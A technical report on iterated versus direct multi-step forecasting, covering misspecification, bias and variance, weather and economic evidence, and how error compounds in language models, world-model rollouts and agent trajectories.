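# Iterated and direct prediction in agents that plan on their own outputs

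## Predicting many steps ahead, and how agents depend on it

Multi-step forecasting means predicting a quantity several time steps beyond the last observation, such as the unemployment rate in six months or the temperature in ten days. The number of steps is called the horizon. A forecaster can build a model that predicts one step ahead and apply it repeatedly, using each prediction as input to the next as if it had been measured, or fit a separate model that predicts the distant outcome directly. Econometricians have debated this choice since the 1960s. The choice also matters in artificial intelligence, because systems that write text, plan ahead or carry out long tasks work partly from their own earlier outputs, so an error in one output becomes part of the input to the next.

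### Two forecasts for the same day

Suppose a forecaster has a long record of daily temperatures and wants to predict the temperature ten days from now. For an *iterated forecast*, she fits a *one-step model*, which predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's. She applies it to today's reading, then applies it to the resulting prediction, and repeats this until she reaches day ten. Only the first of the ten applications uses a measured temperature. For a *direct forecast*, she fits a model to pairs of temperatures recorded ten days apart and applies it once, to today's reading. If $f$ is the one-step model and $y_t$ is today's temperature, the iterated forecast for a horizon of $h$ days is $f(f(\dots f(y_t)))$, with $f$ applied $h$ times. The direct forecast is $g_h(y_t)$, where $g_h$ is a new function for every horizon.

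*A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) uses the same terms, "direct" and "iterated", for forecasts of unemployment six months ahead. Machine-learning papers more often call iterated forecasts "recursive" or "autoregressive".

Weather centres also have to choose between iterated and direct prediction. According to *Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025), all conventional numerical weather models and most AI ones iterate, the AI ones typically in steps of a few hours. With six-hour steps, a four-week forecast requires applying the model 112 times. Direct models avoid this chain but have less data to learn from. The standard reconstruction of past weather covers about 40 years, which gives plenty of examples of six-hour transitions but very few of one season leading to the next. Martin and colleagues therefore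 simulated more climate data with an iterated model, keeping about 15,000 years after discarding the roughly 14% of runs that became unstable. They trained their direct models mostly on this simulated data.

Studies on weather data differ on whether iterated or direct forecasts are more accurate. In *ClimateLearn* (2023), a benchmark for weather and climate models, the iterated forecast did worst of three methods. A network trained on six-hour steps was reasonably accurate at six hours, but its error then grew exponentially with the horizon. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) expected a similar result in *S2S-JEPA*, but their iterated model, which stepped a week at a time, did better than separate direct models from week two through week six. The iterated model's forecasts had a correlation with the observed weather of 0.609 at week one (against 0.620 for the direct models), 0.335 at week two (against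 0.299) and 0.219 at week six (against 0.187).

The winning model, however, had a second stage of training on its own fed-back predictions. Before that stage, when it had trained only on real weeks, it tied the direct models at week one and trailed them at every later week, falling to 0.155 by week six. Iterating alone did not produce the advantage, which seems to have come from training the model on its own outputs.

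### Misspecification, bias and variance

Iterated and direct forecasts can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that today is 10 degrees above normal for the season, and that such departures have two sources, equally strong on average. The part due to passing weather keeps 62% of its size each day, and the part due to a warm sea offshore keeps 98%. A thermometer on land records only their sum. In a one-step model fitted to consecutive days, 80% of a departure remains the next day. Applying the model ten times leaves $0.8^{10}$, about 11%, so the iterated forecast is 1.1 degrees above normal. The true average remaining after ten days is about 41%. A direct model fitted to pairs of days ten days apart recovers that figure and forecasts 4.1 degrees above normal.

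The one-step model here leaves out the sea temperature, and a longer record would not fix that, since 80% is already the correct figure for one day. This is *misspecification*, which means that the true process lies outside the set of models the forecaster is fitting, so more data alone cannot remove the error. *Bias* is the error that remains with unlimited data. *Variance* is the error from estimating on limited data, or how much the fitted model would change if chance had produced a different record. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected squared error of a multi-step forecast into these two terms plus noise that no model could predict.

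According to Marcellino and colleagues, iterating uses data more efficiently than direct prediction but is prone to bias if the one-step model is wrong. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, proved versions of both claims for stable linear systems. Their result on bias applies when the measurements capture only part of the system's state.

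The usual trade-off between iterated and direct prediction doesn't always hold. Green and colleagues show that composing a nonlinear model with itself can produce functions that a direct model of the same form cannot express. On a standard forecasting dataset, they found that the iterated forecast had lower error on average and higher variance than the direct one. Forecasters can also combine the two methods. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes hybrids that iterate first and then fit a direct model to the errors.

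### Where AI systems take in their own outputs

Text generation is the most familiar case. A language model is a one-step model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. To produce a paragraph, software picks a token from that prediction, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Training usually uses a different method called teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it, even if it would have produced different ones. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) points out that the model's predictions are therefore checked on true prefixes during training, but in use it runs on prefixes it generated. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*.

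Another case is planning with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what such a model fundamentally is or what it should predict. In the working sense of the term, a world model takes a state and a candidate action and outputs a predicted next state. In robotics, the state may be a camera image or a compact numerical summary of one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models for language-model agents, where the prediction is the text of the web page, terminal output or user reply that would follow an action.

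To look more than one action ahead, a planner feeds each predicted state back in with the next action. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a *rollout*. For example, a shopping agent might roll out two links on a page. It predicts that one leads to a product page and then a login screen, and that the other leads to a list of results and then a checkout. It then clicks the link whose rollout ends nearer the goal. Because the agent has not visited any of the predicted pages, it has to base the second prediction in each rollout on the first prediction instead of on a real page.

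The remaining case is an agent's *trajectory*, the full record of its run. A language-model agent alternates between actions and replies from its environment, and both go into its context, the text from which the model produces its next output. For example, a coding agent might edit a file, run the tests, and remark that the fault is in the date parser. The edit, the test report and the remark all stay in the context for the next step. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) is about the failed actions and error messages in a trajectory, which remain in the context for later decisions. *Self-conditioning* is the dependence of a model's later outputs on its earlier ones, including its errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models sustained a task for longer when the experimenters cut older turns out of the context.

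These cases nest inside one another. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a generative model as loops within loops, in which the model generates a whole sequence of tokens for each action on the world. An agent that plans in a text world model adds another loop, because the world model also generates each predicted page token by token.

### Open and closed loop

In this report, *open loop* means proceeding without new observations, as a heater on a timer does. *Closed loop* means proceeding with an observation of the real state after each step, as a thermostat does by measuring the room's temperature.

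The literature often uses "open-loop" and "closed-loop" the other way round. MathWorks' *Multistep Neural Network Prediction* describes closed-loop networks as those that "continue to predict when external feedback is missing", and MathWorks' *Time Series Forecasting Using Deep Learning* reserves "open loop" for forecasts that take in the true value at every step. Amo Alonso and Pavone likewise call teacher forcing open-loop and generation from the model's own tokens closed-loop. In that usage the loop runs from the model's output straight back to its input, whereas the loop meant here passes through the world first.

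By this definition the iterated temperature forecast is open loop, and so is a rollout. An imagined plan uses no new observations until the agent starts to carry it out, so it is an iterated forecast in the strict sense. Theorems about iterated forecasts therefore apply to it wherever their assumptions hold, but they usually assume linearity, and learned world models are rarely linear. Many planners limit how long they act without new observations by imagining several steps, taking only the first action, observing the result and planning again. Such an agent acts in closed loop, although each plan it makes is still open loop.

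### Where the comparison with forecasting is loose

An acting agent is only partly like a forecaster who iterates, because its context mixes observations with the model's own outputs. In the earlier coding example, the test report is an observation. If the edit broke something, the report may show it, and the next step can start from the real state of the program. The remark about the date parser is a model output, and if it is wrong, the agent may never observe anything that contradicts it. How far an early mistake spreads depends on the mix of observations and outputs, and on how strongly each part influences the next output. This has to be measured, because it can't be derived from theorems about temperature forecasts.

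Closing the loop also has a limit, because observing the result of an action can correct an agent's information but doesn't undo the damage. An agent that deletes the wrong directory may accurately observe that the directory is gone, but this doesn't restore it. Weather forecasters don't have this problem. A forecaster who is wrong about day three learns the true temperature when that day comes, and her error doesn't affect the weather.

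Text generation also resembles forecasting only loosely, but for a different reason. An appended token becomes part of the text and need not be an estimate of some true token. The resemblance is closer when the text makes claims, as when later lines of a calculation use a false intermediate result.

Economic forecasting also differs from planning because an agent's actions change the process it is predicting. Marcellino and colleagues predict a series from its own past, sometimes with the past of one other series, and the forecaster's future actions are not an input. An agent needs a forecast for each sequence of actions it might take, and with five possible actions at each of ten steps there are nearly ten million sequences. A one-step model can handle any of them by being applied repeatedly, taking one action as input each time. A direct model has to take the whole sequence as input, so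 it grows with the number of steps. Fitting each horizon separately, the economist's fallback, is therefore much more demanding for a planner. In the linear setting of Somalwar and colleagues, with one measured quantity and one control input, predicting all ten steps directly means estimating 110 coefficients, against two for the one-step model.

Acting also takes the agent into situations that its training data may not cover. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite a result from system identification, the branch of engineering that fits models to measured systems. A model fitted to data collected without feedback can be arbitrarily poor under the conditions that feedback control produces, even when its ordinary prediction error is small. They interpret exposure bias in language models as the same effect, but this is only an analogy for now because there is no formal theory yet for long, nonlinear generation.

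Selection is another source of error. Unlike an economist who reports the forecast a model gives, a planner produces many forecasts and acts on the one that looks best. Someone who compares forecasts for thirty resorts and books the warmest has probably chosen one whose forecast was too warm, even if the forecasts are right on average. The Shanghai team wrote that optimizing inside a learned model "actively searches for model errors".

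Feeding a model's outputs back into it amplifies an existing error only when the *amplification factor*, the number by which each further step multiplies that error, is above 1. In the temperature example the factor is 0.8, so an error of one degree in the forecast for day three adds 0.8 of a degree to the forecast for day four and only about 0.2 to day ten. The iterated forecast was still three degrees too low, because the rule itself was wrong and each application repeated the fault. A model can therefore fail at long range even when individual errors shrink, and when the factor is above 1, even a very good one-step model will eventually predict badly. An agent that acts can counter both kinds of failure if observations arrive often enough and it gives them enough weight relative to its own earlier words.

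## Why iterating a wrong model differs from fitting each horizon directly

In the temperature example, the thermometer recorded the sum of two departures that faded at different speeds. An even simpler case has a single source and an imperfect instrument, and it gives exact formulas for the difference between the iterated and direct forecasts.

### A hidden state and a noisy instrument

Suppose a state $x_t$ follows

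$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + w_t,$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $w_t$ is fresh noise at each step. Nobody sees $x_t$ itself. An instrument gives the reading $y_t = x_t + v_t$, where the measurement error $v_t$ has no connection with the state or with the errors in other readings. All quantities are departures from their averages. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the readings' variance that comes from the state. The remaining $1-\lambda$ comes from the instrument.

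When a forecaster regresses a reading on the one $h$ steps earlier, the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the readings. Measurement errors at different times are uncorrelated, so the covariance comes entirely from the state, and a fraction $a^h$ of the state remains after $h$ steps. The slope is therefore $\lambda a^h$, where $\lambda$ is the state's share of the variance of the readings, and the direct forecast is the latest reading multiplied by this slope.

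The one-step slope is $\lambda a$. The iterated forecast applies it $h$ times, which gives $(\lambda a)^h = \lambda^h a^h$, whereas the direct coefficient is $\lambda a^h$. The latest reading contains one measurement error, so it is correct to discount it by $\lambda$ once. Iterating repeats the discount at every step, as if each prediction were another noisy measurement.

With $a = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.8$ and a horizon of five steps, the iterated coefficient is $0.72^5$, about 0.19, and the direct one is 0.47. If the latest reading is 10 units above average, the forecasts are 1.9 and 4.7. The expected squared error, as a fraction of the variance of the readings, is

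$$(1-\rho_h^2) + (c-\rho_h)^2,$$

where $c$ is the coefficient the forecaster uses and $\rho_h = \lambda a^h$ is the correlation between readings $h$ steps apart. The second term is zero for the direct forecast. The errors come to 0.85 for the iterated forecast and 0.78 for the direct one. Someone who knew the true model and weighted all past readings optimally would reach 0.76, so the direct forecast is already near the floor.

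As in the temperature example, more data doesn't close this gap, because 0.72 is already the correct slope for one step. With an amplification factor of 0.72, the iterated forecast returns to the average too fast rather than diverging. The two coefficients are equal at one step, furthest apart at six (by 0.29), and only 0.10 apart at twenty, when both forecasts are close to the average.

The statistician R. J. Bhansali derived a general formula for how much iterating increases the error at two steps, and Chevillon (2005) reproduces it in a survey of this literature, *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*. The ratio of the iterated forecast's error to the direct forecast's error is $1 + (\rho_2 - \rho_1^2)^2/(1-\rho_2^2)$. Here, the iterated error is 3% larger at two steps and, by the same calculation, 10% larger at five.

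### When the one-step model is right

Now let the instrument be perfect, so that $\lambda = 1$. Both methods aim at the same coefficient, $a^h$, and they differ only in how precisely a limited record pins it down. From $T$ readings, the fitted one-step slope has a sampling variance of about $(1-a^2)/T$. Raising the slope to the power $h$ multiplies a small error in it by $ha^{h-1}$, so the iterated coefficient has variance

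$$\frac{(h a^{h-1})^2(1-a^2)}{T}.$$

For the direct coefficient the standard large-sample formula is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\frac{(1+a^2)(1-a^{2h})}{1-a^2} - 2h a^{2h}\right].$$

At a horizon of five steps these give:

| $a$ | Iterated | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07/T | 1.66/T |
| 0.9 | 2.04/T | 2.72/T |
| 0.99 | 0.46/T | 0.47/T |

The iterated method is always more accurate here, but the margin varies greatly with $a$. With $a = 0.5$, the true five-step coefficient is 0.03. An error of 0.01 in the fitted slope changes its fifth power by only 0.003, so the iterated forecaster almost always gets close to the true coefficient. The direct forecaster has to estimate that coefficient from pairs of readings that are almost unrelated. With $a = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 in the slope becomes 0.033 in its fifth power, and the iterated method loses most of its advantage.

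Green and colleagues give a general version of this calculation, in which the variance of the iterated forecast equals the one-step variance times a multiplier that depends on the derivatives of the composed model. In this example the multiplier is $(ha^{h-1})^2$, about 0.1 for $a=0.5$ and 10.8 for $a=0.9$. It describes how an error in the fitted coefficient affects the forecast. The amplification factor describes an error in the predicted state, and it is $a$ itself, which is below 1 in both cases. The model with $a=0.9$ therefore damps errors in its state but magnifies errors in its coefficient.

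For a forecaster with 100 readings and $a = 0.9$, estimation adds 0.020 to the squared error of the iterated forecast and 0.027 to that of the direct one, again as fractions of the series' variance. The bias from a 20% share of measurement error was 0.078, so a moderately bad instrument matters far more here than choosing the more efficient estimator. Consistent with this, simulations by Green and colleagues found that direct forecasts did better when measurement noise dominated, and iterated forecasts did better when noise in the process itself dominated.

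### Training a one-step model on several steps

An intermediate option is to keep the one-step model but choose its coefficient so that the *iterated* forecasts fit the data, which means minimising a loss that includes errors several steps ahead. According to Chevillon, the economist Lawrence Klein proposed this in 1971. Machine-learning researchers now train dynamics models in a similar way to reduce compounding error.

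In the noisy-instrument example, a forecaster who cares only about step five should use a factor of 0.86, whose fifth power is 0.47, instead of the 0.72 that one-step training gives. David Findley gave the general rule in 1983 that the best factor for forecasting $h$ steps ahead is the $h$-th root of the correlation between readings $h$ steps apart. A factor chosen this way gives worse forecasts at other horizons. For one step ahead, using 0.86 instead of 0.72 raises the squared error from 0.48 to 0.50.

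If the loss sums the errors over all five steps, the best factor is a compromise of about 0.84. The total excess error relative to five separate direct forecasts is then 0.021, compared with 0.204 for the model trained on one step. Changing the training loss therefore removes about nine tenths of the excess error without adding parameters. *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* (2015) similarly concludes that differences between iterated and direct forecasts "arise chiefly from the method of fitting", with the details depending on how the model is wrong.

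This also explains an apparent contradiction in recent work. Green and colleagues argue that linear models have no bias gap between the two strategies. They compare the best coefficients available to each strategy, and some one-step factor (0.86 here) does reproduce the direct forecast when iterated. Somalwar and colleagues prove that there is a gap, but they compare the coefficients that fitting produces. Findley had also found an exception to the claim of no gap. If readings an even number of steps apart are negatively correlated, no one-lag model can match the direct forecast by iteration, because a negative number has no real even root.

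### The two orderings

Somalwar and colleagues turned these observations into theorems about stable linear systems with any number of state variables. They consider three ways to predict the next $H$ steps from the latest observation and the planned control inputs. The first fits a one-step model by minimizing its one-step error, then iterates it. The second fits a one-step model by minimizing the error of its iterated forecasts. The third fits an unrestricted linear predictor for each horizon.

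When the observation reveals the whole state, ordinary one-step training, multi-step training of the one-step model, and the direct predictor all have no bias, and their estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. The constant in front of $1/N$ is smallest for ordinary one-step training, which reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that theory allows. The constant is at least as large for multi-step training, which still uses the fact that the same rule applies at each step but has a loss that contains the noise of several steps. It is largest for the direct predictor, which doesn't use the repeated rule and has more coefficients to estimate as the horizon grows.

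Part of this was already known. Chevillon credits H. N. Johnston with a 1974 proof that one-step training is the most efficient choice when a linear model is correct, and Paul Kabaila with a 1981 extension to nonlinear processes. The newer work adds the comparison with the direct predictor and formulas for the size of each error. For a single state variable without control inputs, the advantage of iterating disappears as $a$ approaches 1, as the table above suggests. In larger systems, the advantage remains if one component of the state is very persistent and another is not. In simulations with two components, it didn't shrink as the first became more persistent.

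When the observation includes only part of the state, or contains measurement noise, the order of the biases reverses. The direct predictor has the least bias, the one-step model with multi-step training comes next, and ordinary one-step training has the most (ties are possible). This is because direct fitting minimizes multi-step error over all linear predictors, while multi-step training minimizes it over the smaller set that some one-step model can produce by iteration. Ordinary training picks a member of that smaller set by another criterion, so it can't do better than multi-step training.

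The argument only works if the direct predictor can represent anything that iteration can produce. This is true of linear models but may not be true of nonlinear ones. In an example from Green and colleagues, iterating a one-step model with three terms gives a two-step forecast with five, which a direct model with the original three can't match. On real data, they tested only two-step forecasts, using networks with just two hidden units.

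Somalwar and colleagues also tested one nonlinear system, using 200 simulated datasets of 300 observations each and horizons from 5 to 25. Both orderings held. The nonlinearity was mild, however, because the system becomes almost linear once the predictor receives the square of one variable as an extra input. The result is encouraging for the theory, but it is weak evidence about a neural world model, whose errors can grow in ways that are impossible in a stable linear system.

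### Bias in the other direction

A noisy instrument makes the iterated forecast fade too fast, while other kinds of hidden state make it fade too slowly. In an example from Somalwar and colleagues, the state has two components. At each step, each component keeps 90% of its value, and the first also gains the full value of the second. The instrument reads only the first component, with some noise. A one-step model fitted to these readings has a factor of 0.99, although the true factor is 0.9.

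The one-step model is again correct about one step. A high reading usually means that the second component has been pushing upward for some time, so the next reading tends to be almost as high. But the push dies away, and a model that uses only the latest reading cannot represent that. Working through their example gives a direct coefficient of 0.37 after twenty steps and an iterated one of 0.80, so the iterated model predicts that four fifths of the departure will remain when little more than a third does.

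Even this forecast eventually returns to the average. Somalwar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from a stable linear system, the fitted one-step factor can't exceed 1, however little of the state is observed. Iterated forecasts can therefore be badly wrong at intermediate horizons, but they can't grow without bound. The proof doesn't guarantee this for a model fitted to a short record.

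The bias can also change sign with the horizon. *Local Projections or VARs?* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2025) uses a series that keeps 85% of its value per step, with a further tenth of each shock arriving one step late. A one-step model fitted to a long record of this series has a factor of 0.87. Iterating the model puts the remaining effect of a shock at 0.76 after two steps, below the true 0.81, and at 0.26 after ten steps, above the true 0.22. Scaling up the whole path to correct the two-step forecast would therefore make the ten-step forecast worse.

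### Using the forecasts to control something

Prediction error does not measure control performance, though a better forecast should help a planner. Somalwar and colleagues therefore put their predictors inside a closed-loop controller that plans $H$ steps ahead and replans after every action. Its objective penalises both deviations from the target and large control inputs.

When the observation reveals the whole state, they prove that, for large samples, ordinary one-step training gives a control cost at least as close to the ideal as multi-step training does, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with the planning horizon. They have no theorem for the direct predictor. In a simulation with a planning horizon of 20, ordinary one-step training again did best, followed by the direct predictor and then multi-step training of the one-step model. For forecasting, the theory ranks multi-step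 training ahead of the direct predictor.

The failures were more serious when the controller observed only part of the state. In one simulated system with a persistence parameter of 0.6, the controllers based on one-step models eventually kept the system stable, but the one with ordinary training failed to when data were scarce. With the parameter at 0.75, only the controller based on direct prediction kept the system stable. This system is stable without any control, so the controllers based on one-step models destabilized it, even though they received a real observation after every action.

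Somalwar and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the direct predictor is closer to the best available one, so the controller derived from it is more likely to stabilise the system. Second, errors many steps ahead come mostly from the slowest-fading parts of the system, so fitting to those errors makes the model accurate about the parts that matter most for stability. They offer these explanations for a few simulations and leave the theory for future work. All the controllers also react only to the latest observation, and one that used earlier observations as well might have avoided the problem.

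### How much misspecification is enough

Since the iterated forecast has less variance and the direct one less bias, there must be a degree of misspecification at which they tie. For the noisy instrument with $a = 0.9$ and five steps, it is possible to work out roughly where. If the share of measurement error $1-\lambda$ is small, the bias in the iterated coefficient is about $4a^5(1-\lambda)$. Its square equals the difference between the two sampling variances when

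$$1-\lambda \approx \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

With 100 readings, direct forecasting pays once measurement error makes up about 3.5% of the variance. With 10,000 readings, 0.35% is enough.

If the misspecification is fixed, the direct forecast will therefore be better with enough data, even when the model is almost right, because the variances shrink to zero as the sample grows but the bias remains. A theory that assumes fixed misspecification and an unlimited sample is little help in choosing between the two forecasts with only 200 observations.

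Frank Schorfheide addressed this problem in 2005 by letting the misspecification shrink as the sample grows. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (González-Casasús and Schorfheide, 2025) presents the current form of the idea. The data follow the forecaster's model plus a disturbance made of past shocks, and the disturbance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate at which the threshold in the example falls. The squared bias and the variance then both shrink like $1/T$, so neither dominates in the limit, and the large-sample formulas preserve the trade-off that a forecaster faces in a real sample. Econometricians call this assumption *local misspecification*. They don't take it literally, and Montiel Olea and colleagues describe it as a technical device meant to capture how estimators behave in finite samples.

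Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* that measurement error, missing lags, missing variables and aggregation over time can all appear in a model's residuals as leftover effects of past shocks. They suspect the same is true of slight nonlinearity and slowly changing parameters, but haven't proved it. The noisy instrument is thus one example of a large class of model errors.

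When direct forecasting becomes the better choice depends heavily on how persistent the series is. With $a = 0.5$ and five steps, the direct forecast would not be better with 100 readings, however large the measurement error. It would need thousands, because there is almost nothing left to predict at that distance and the direct method estimates it so imprecisely. Andrew Weiss proved in 1991 that multi-step training reaches the lowest multi-step error a model can achieve, whatever is wrong with the model. But Chevillon reports that in Weiss's simulations with 100 observations, multi-step training helped only when the process was close to a random walk or the model left out a lagged explanatory variable.

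Chevillon and Hendry (2004) go further in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, holding that gains from direct forecasting in finite samples require both misspecification and non-stationarity, meaning a process whose statistical behaviour changes over time. Taken literally, this seems too strong, though it holds up better as a rule of thumb for short records. The noisy-instrument process with $a = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ is stationary, yet with 100 readings, bias and estimation error together add about 0.10 to the iterated forecast's squared error and only about 0.03 to the direct forecast's. But $a = 0.9$ is fairly close to a random walk, and measurement error produces the negative correlation between successive residuals that they name as a favourable condition.

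Two other kinds of misspecification favour the direct method. One is long memory, where correlations decay more slowly than exponentially. Chevillon describes simulations by George Tiao and Ruey Tsay in which a standard short-memory model did better when fitted separately for each horizon than when fitted once and iterated. For a process close to non-stationarity, the gain grew from 6% at four steps to 26% at twenty and 70% at a hundred. In the noisy-instrument example, by contrast, the gain disappears at long horizons.

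The other kind is an unmodeled past jump in a series' average level. *Multi-Step Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts* (Chevillon, 2008) finds that such jumps distort the iterated and direct estimates differently, and that iterating does relatively well only if the jump came near the end of the record.

### Adding lags

The one-step model in the example fails because it looks at only one reading. Earlier readings also carry information about the hidden state, and a model that uses them can partly average out the measurement error. With unlimited data, $a = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.8$ and a horizon of five steps, the squared errors are:

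| Readings used | Iterated | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.777 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.760 |

The floor is 0.759. Adding a second reading removes most of the gap between the methods, and adding a third removes nearly all of it, even though no finite number of readings makes the one-step model exactly right. Iterating with two readings is better than forecasting directly from one.

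A one-step model with $p$ lags reproduces the correlations in the data well up to about $p$ steps apart and extrapolates beyond that, while the direct method measures the relation at each distance. As $p$ grows, the iterated forecast extrapolates less, until the two methods use the same information. Bhansali proved in 1993 that the two estimators have the same distribution in large samples if the number of lags grows slowly enough as the sample grows. In 2003, Ching-Kang Ing showed that with a fixed number of lags, iterating is more accurate in large samples if the model has at least as many lags as the true process, and the direct forecast is more accurate if it has fewer.

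Montiel Olea and colleagues study the same convergence for impulse responses, which trace the effect of a single shock over the following periods. Economists estimate them by iterating a vector autoregression, a one-step model of several series, or by local projection, which runs a direct regression for each horizon. In a simulation with 240 observations of the series with late-arriving shocks, the iterated estimate with one lag was centred on the wrong value but was less scattered than the direct estimate, which was centred correctly. With four lags, the iterated estimate lost nearly all its bias up to a horizon of four, and its scatter rose to match that of the direct estimate.

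This trade-off between bias and variance has been proved to hold in general under local misspecification. If the dominant part of the process needs $p_0$ lags, the bias at horizon $h$ disappears in large samples once the model has more than $p_0 + h$ lags. The long lags remove the bias because they turn the iterated method into the direct one, so the variance also rises to that of the direct method. The iterated forecaster therefore can't keep the lower variance and be sure of having no bias, which affects how far to trust the confidence intervals that come with an iterated estimate.

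A forecaster with a short record therefore has to choose the number of lags and the method together. González-Casasús and Schorfheide provide a criterion that estimates the forecast error of each combination and is also used to choose how strongly to pull the coefficients toward values fixed in advance. In their simulations, the criterion did only slightly worse than always iterating when the model was right, and much better when the model was wrong. Although the criterion is correct on average, no amount of data makes it certain, because misspecification of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ can change which method is better but is too small to measure reliably with $T$ observations.

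## What comparisons on economic data found

Forecasters can seldom tell from their own records how wrong their one-step models are, so economists have compared the errors of iterated and direct forecasts on large collections of series. There was little evidence until 2006. The largest earlier comparison that Marcellino and colleagues could find covered nine US series and had mixed results, so they ran one on 170.

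### Forecasts of 170 monthly series

The series cover output, employment, construction, orders, interest rates, share prices, wages, consumer prices and money, mostly from 1959 to 2002. Marcellino and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to the data up to January 1979 and forecast each series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead from its own past. They then repeated this with each additional month of data. The models used four lags, twelve lags, or a number up to twelve chosen each month by a statistical criterion. The researchers tried both Akaike's criterion (AIC) and the Bayes criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra lags more heavily and so tends to give shorter models.

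The table shows the mean squared error of the direct forecast divided by that of the iterated forecast, averaged over the 170 series. A figure above 1 means the iterated forecast was more accurate.

| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

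Most of these differences are small. The direct forecast is slightly more accurate with few lags at horizons up to about a year, while the iterated forecast is more accurate with many lags or at two years. Results for individual series vary much more than the averages. At 24 months with twelve lags, the direct forecast's error was at least 29% larger than the iterated forecast's for a tenth of the series and at least 7% smaller for another tenth. Of the eight versions (two methods, each with four lag rules), an iterated one had the lowest error for 70% of the series at three months and 81% at 24 months.

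The direct method's average gains came from the 35 series for prices, wages and money. With four lags, it reduced the mean squared error on these series by 4% at three months, 10% at six and 13% at twelve. On the other 135 series, it had no average advantage at any horizon under any lag rule. But the iterated method could achieve the same gains by using more lags. On the 35 series, going from four lags to twelve cut its error by 21% at six months, and the direct method with twelve lags did no better.

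Marcellino and colleagues suspect that these series have a large moving-average term, meaning that the latest shock partly reverses in the next period. For the eight wage and price series where the direct forecast helped most, they estimated moving-average coefficients between 0.50 and 0.94. The coefficient sets how slowly the weights on past readings should fade. In the noisy-instrument example it is 0.41, so each reading should get 41% of the weight of the next newer one, and two or three readings are enough. With a coefficient of 0.9, a four-lag model drops a fifth reading that should get roughly two thirds of the weight of the latest, and a twelve-lag model drops a thirteenth that should get about 28%.

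### Why the more robust method lost

Theorists had leaned toward the direct forecast because hardly anyone believes that an economy follows a four-lag equation exactly. The results of Marcellino and colleagues support that doubt. They simulated 200 artificial copies of the data set in which the one-step models were exactly right. The direct forecast was usually worse in these copies, because it had no model error to correct and its estimates were noisier. With four lags, none of the copies gave an average ratio at twelve months as low as the 1.00 in the real data. The four-lag models are therefore wrong in a way that hurts the iterated forecast. The direct forecast corrected for this, but its extra variance roughly cancelled the benefit.

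At 24 months, direct forecasts were less accurate than iterated ones. Sampling variance may be the cause, since in 1979 a forecaster had about 240 monthly transitions to learn from but only ten two-year stretches that didn't overlap. If so, the direct forecast should catch up as the record lengthens, and it did slightly in the second half of the test period. In the 2004 draft of the study, Marcellino and colleagues concluded that the one-step models were good approximations to the best linear predictor, so the reduction in bias from direct forecasting did not justify the extra sampling variance. That conclusion holds for records of this length, but with a much longer one, the same small faults in the one-step models could favor the direct forecast.

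The 170 series also provide less evidence than 170 unrelated series would. More than a dozen are indexes of industrial production, which tend to rise and fall together. The significance tests allow for these common movements because the artificial copies reproduce them, but the study still covers only one country, one period and linear models.

### More predictors

Marcellino and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,000 random pairs of series, forecasting each series from the past of both. The direct forecast fell further behind, and with twelve lags its average error ratio at 24 months rose from 1.10 to 1.16, as one would expect when a regression has twice as many slopes to estimate from the same few two-year stretches.

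Using many predictors also makes iterated forecasting harder. To take a second step, the forecaster must forecast next month's value of every predictor, whereas a direct regression uses only today's values. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, condensed the same 170 series into five factors to keep this manageable. They sorted the series into five groups and took from each the one combination that captures most of the group's common movement. Then they iterated a model of the target series and these factors. The factors improved the forecasts for most kinds of series, with prices and wages the main exception, but they could also increase the bias.

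Pesaran and colleagues also found better ways to fit the direct forecast. Two twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of shocks, so their errors are correlated, and the usual fitting and lag-selection methods ignore this. Correcting the AIC for the overlap helped in most cases, and so did splitting the data into non-overlapping sets and fitting them jointly. The direct method may have done worse in the 2006 study partly because of how people normally fit it. But among forecasts from a series' own past, the iterated ones were again best overall, particularly at long horizons.

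### Estimating what an action would do

A central bank deciding whether to raise interest rates wants to know how the economy would differ if it did. An impulse response measures this difference for one unexpected change. It is fairly close to what a planner needs from a world model, although it covers a single action rather than a sequence. Economists can estimate it directly with a local projection or iteratively with a vector autoregression (VAR).

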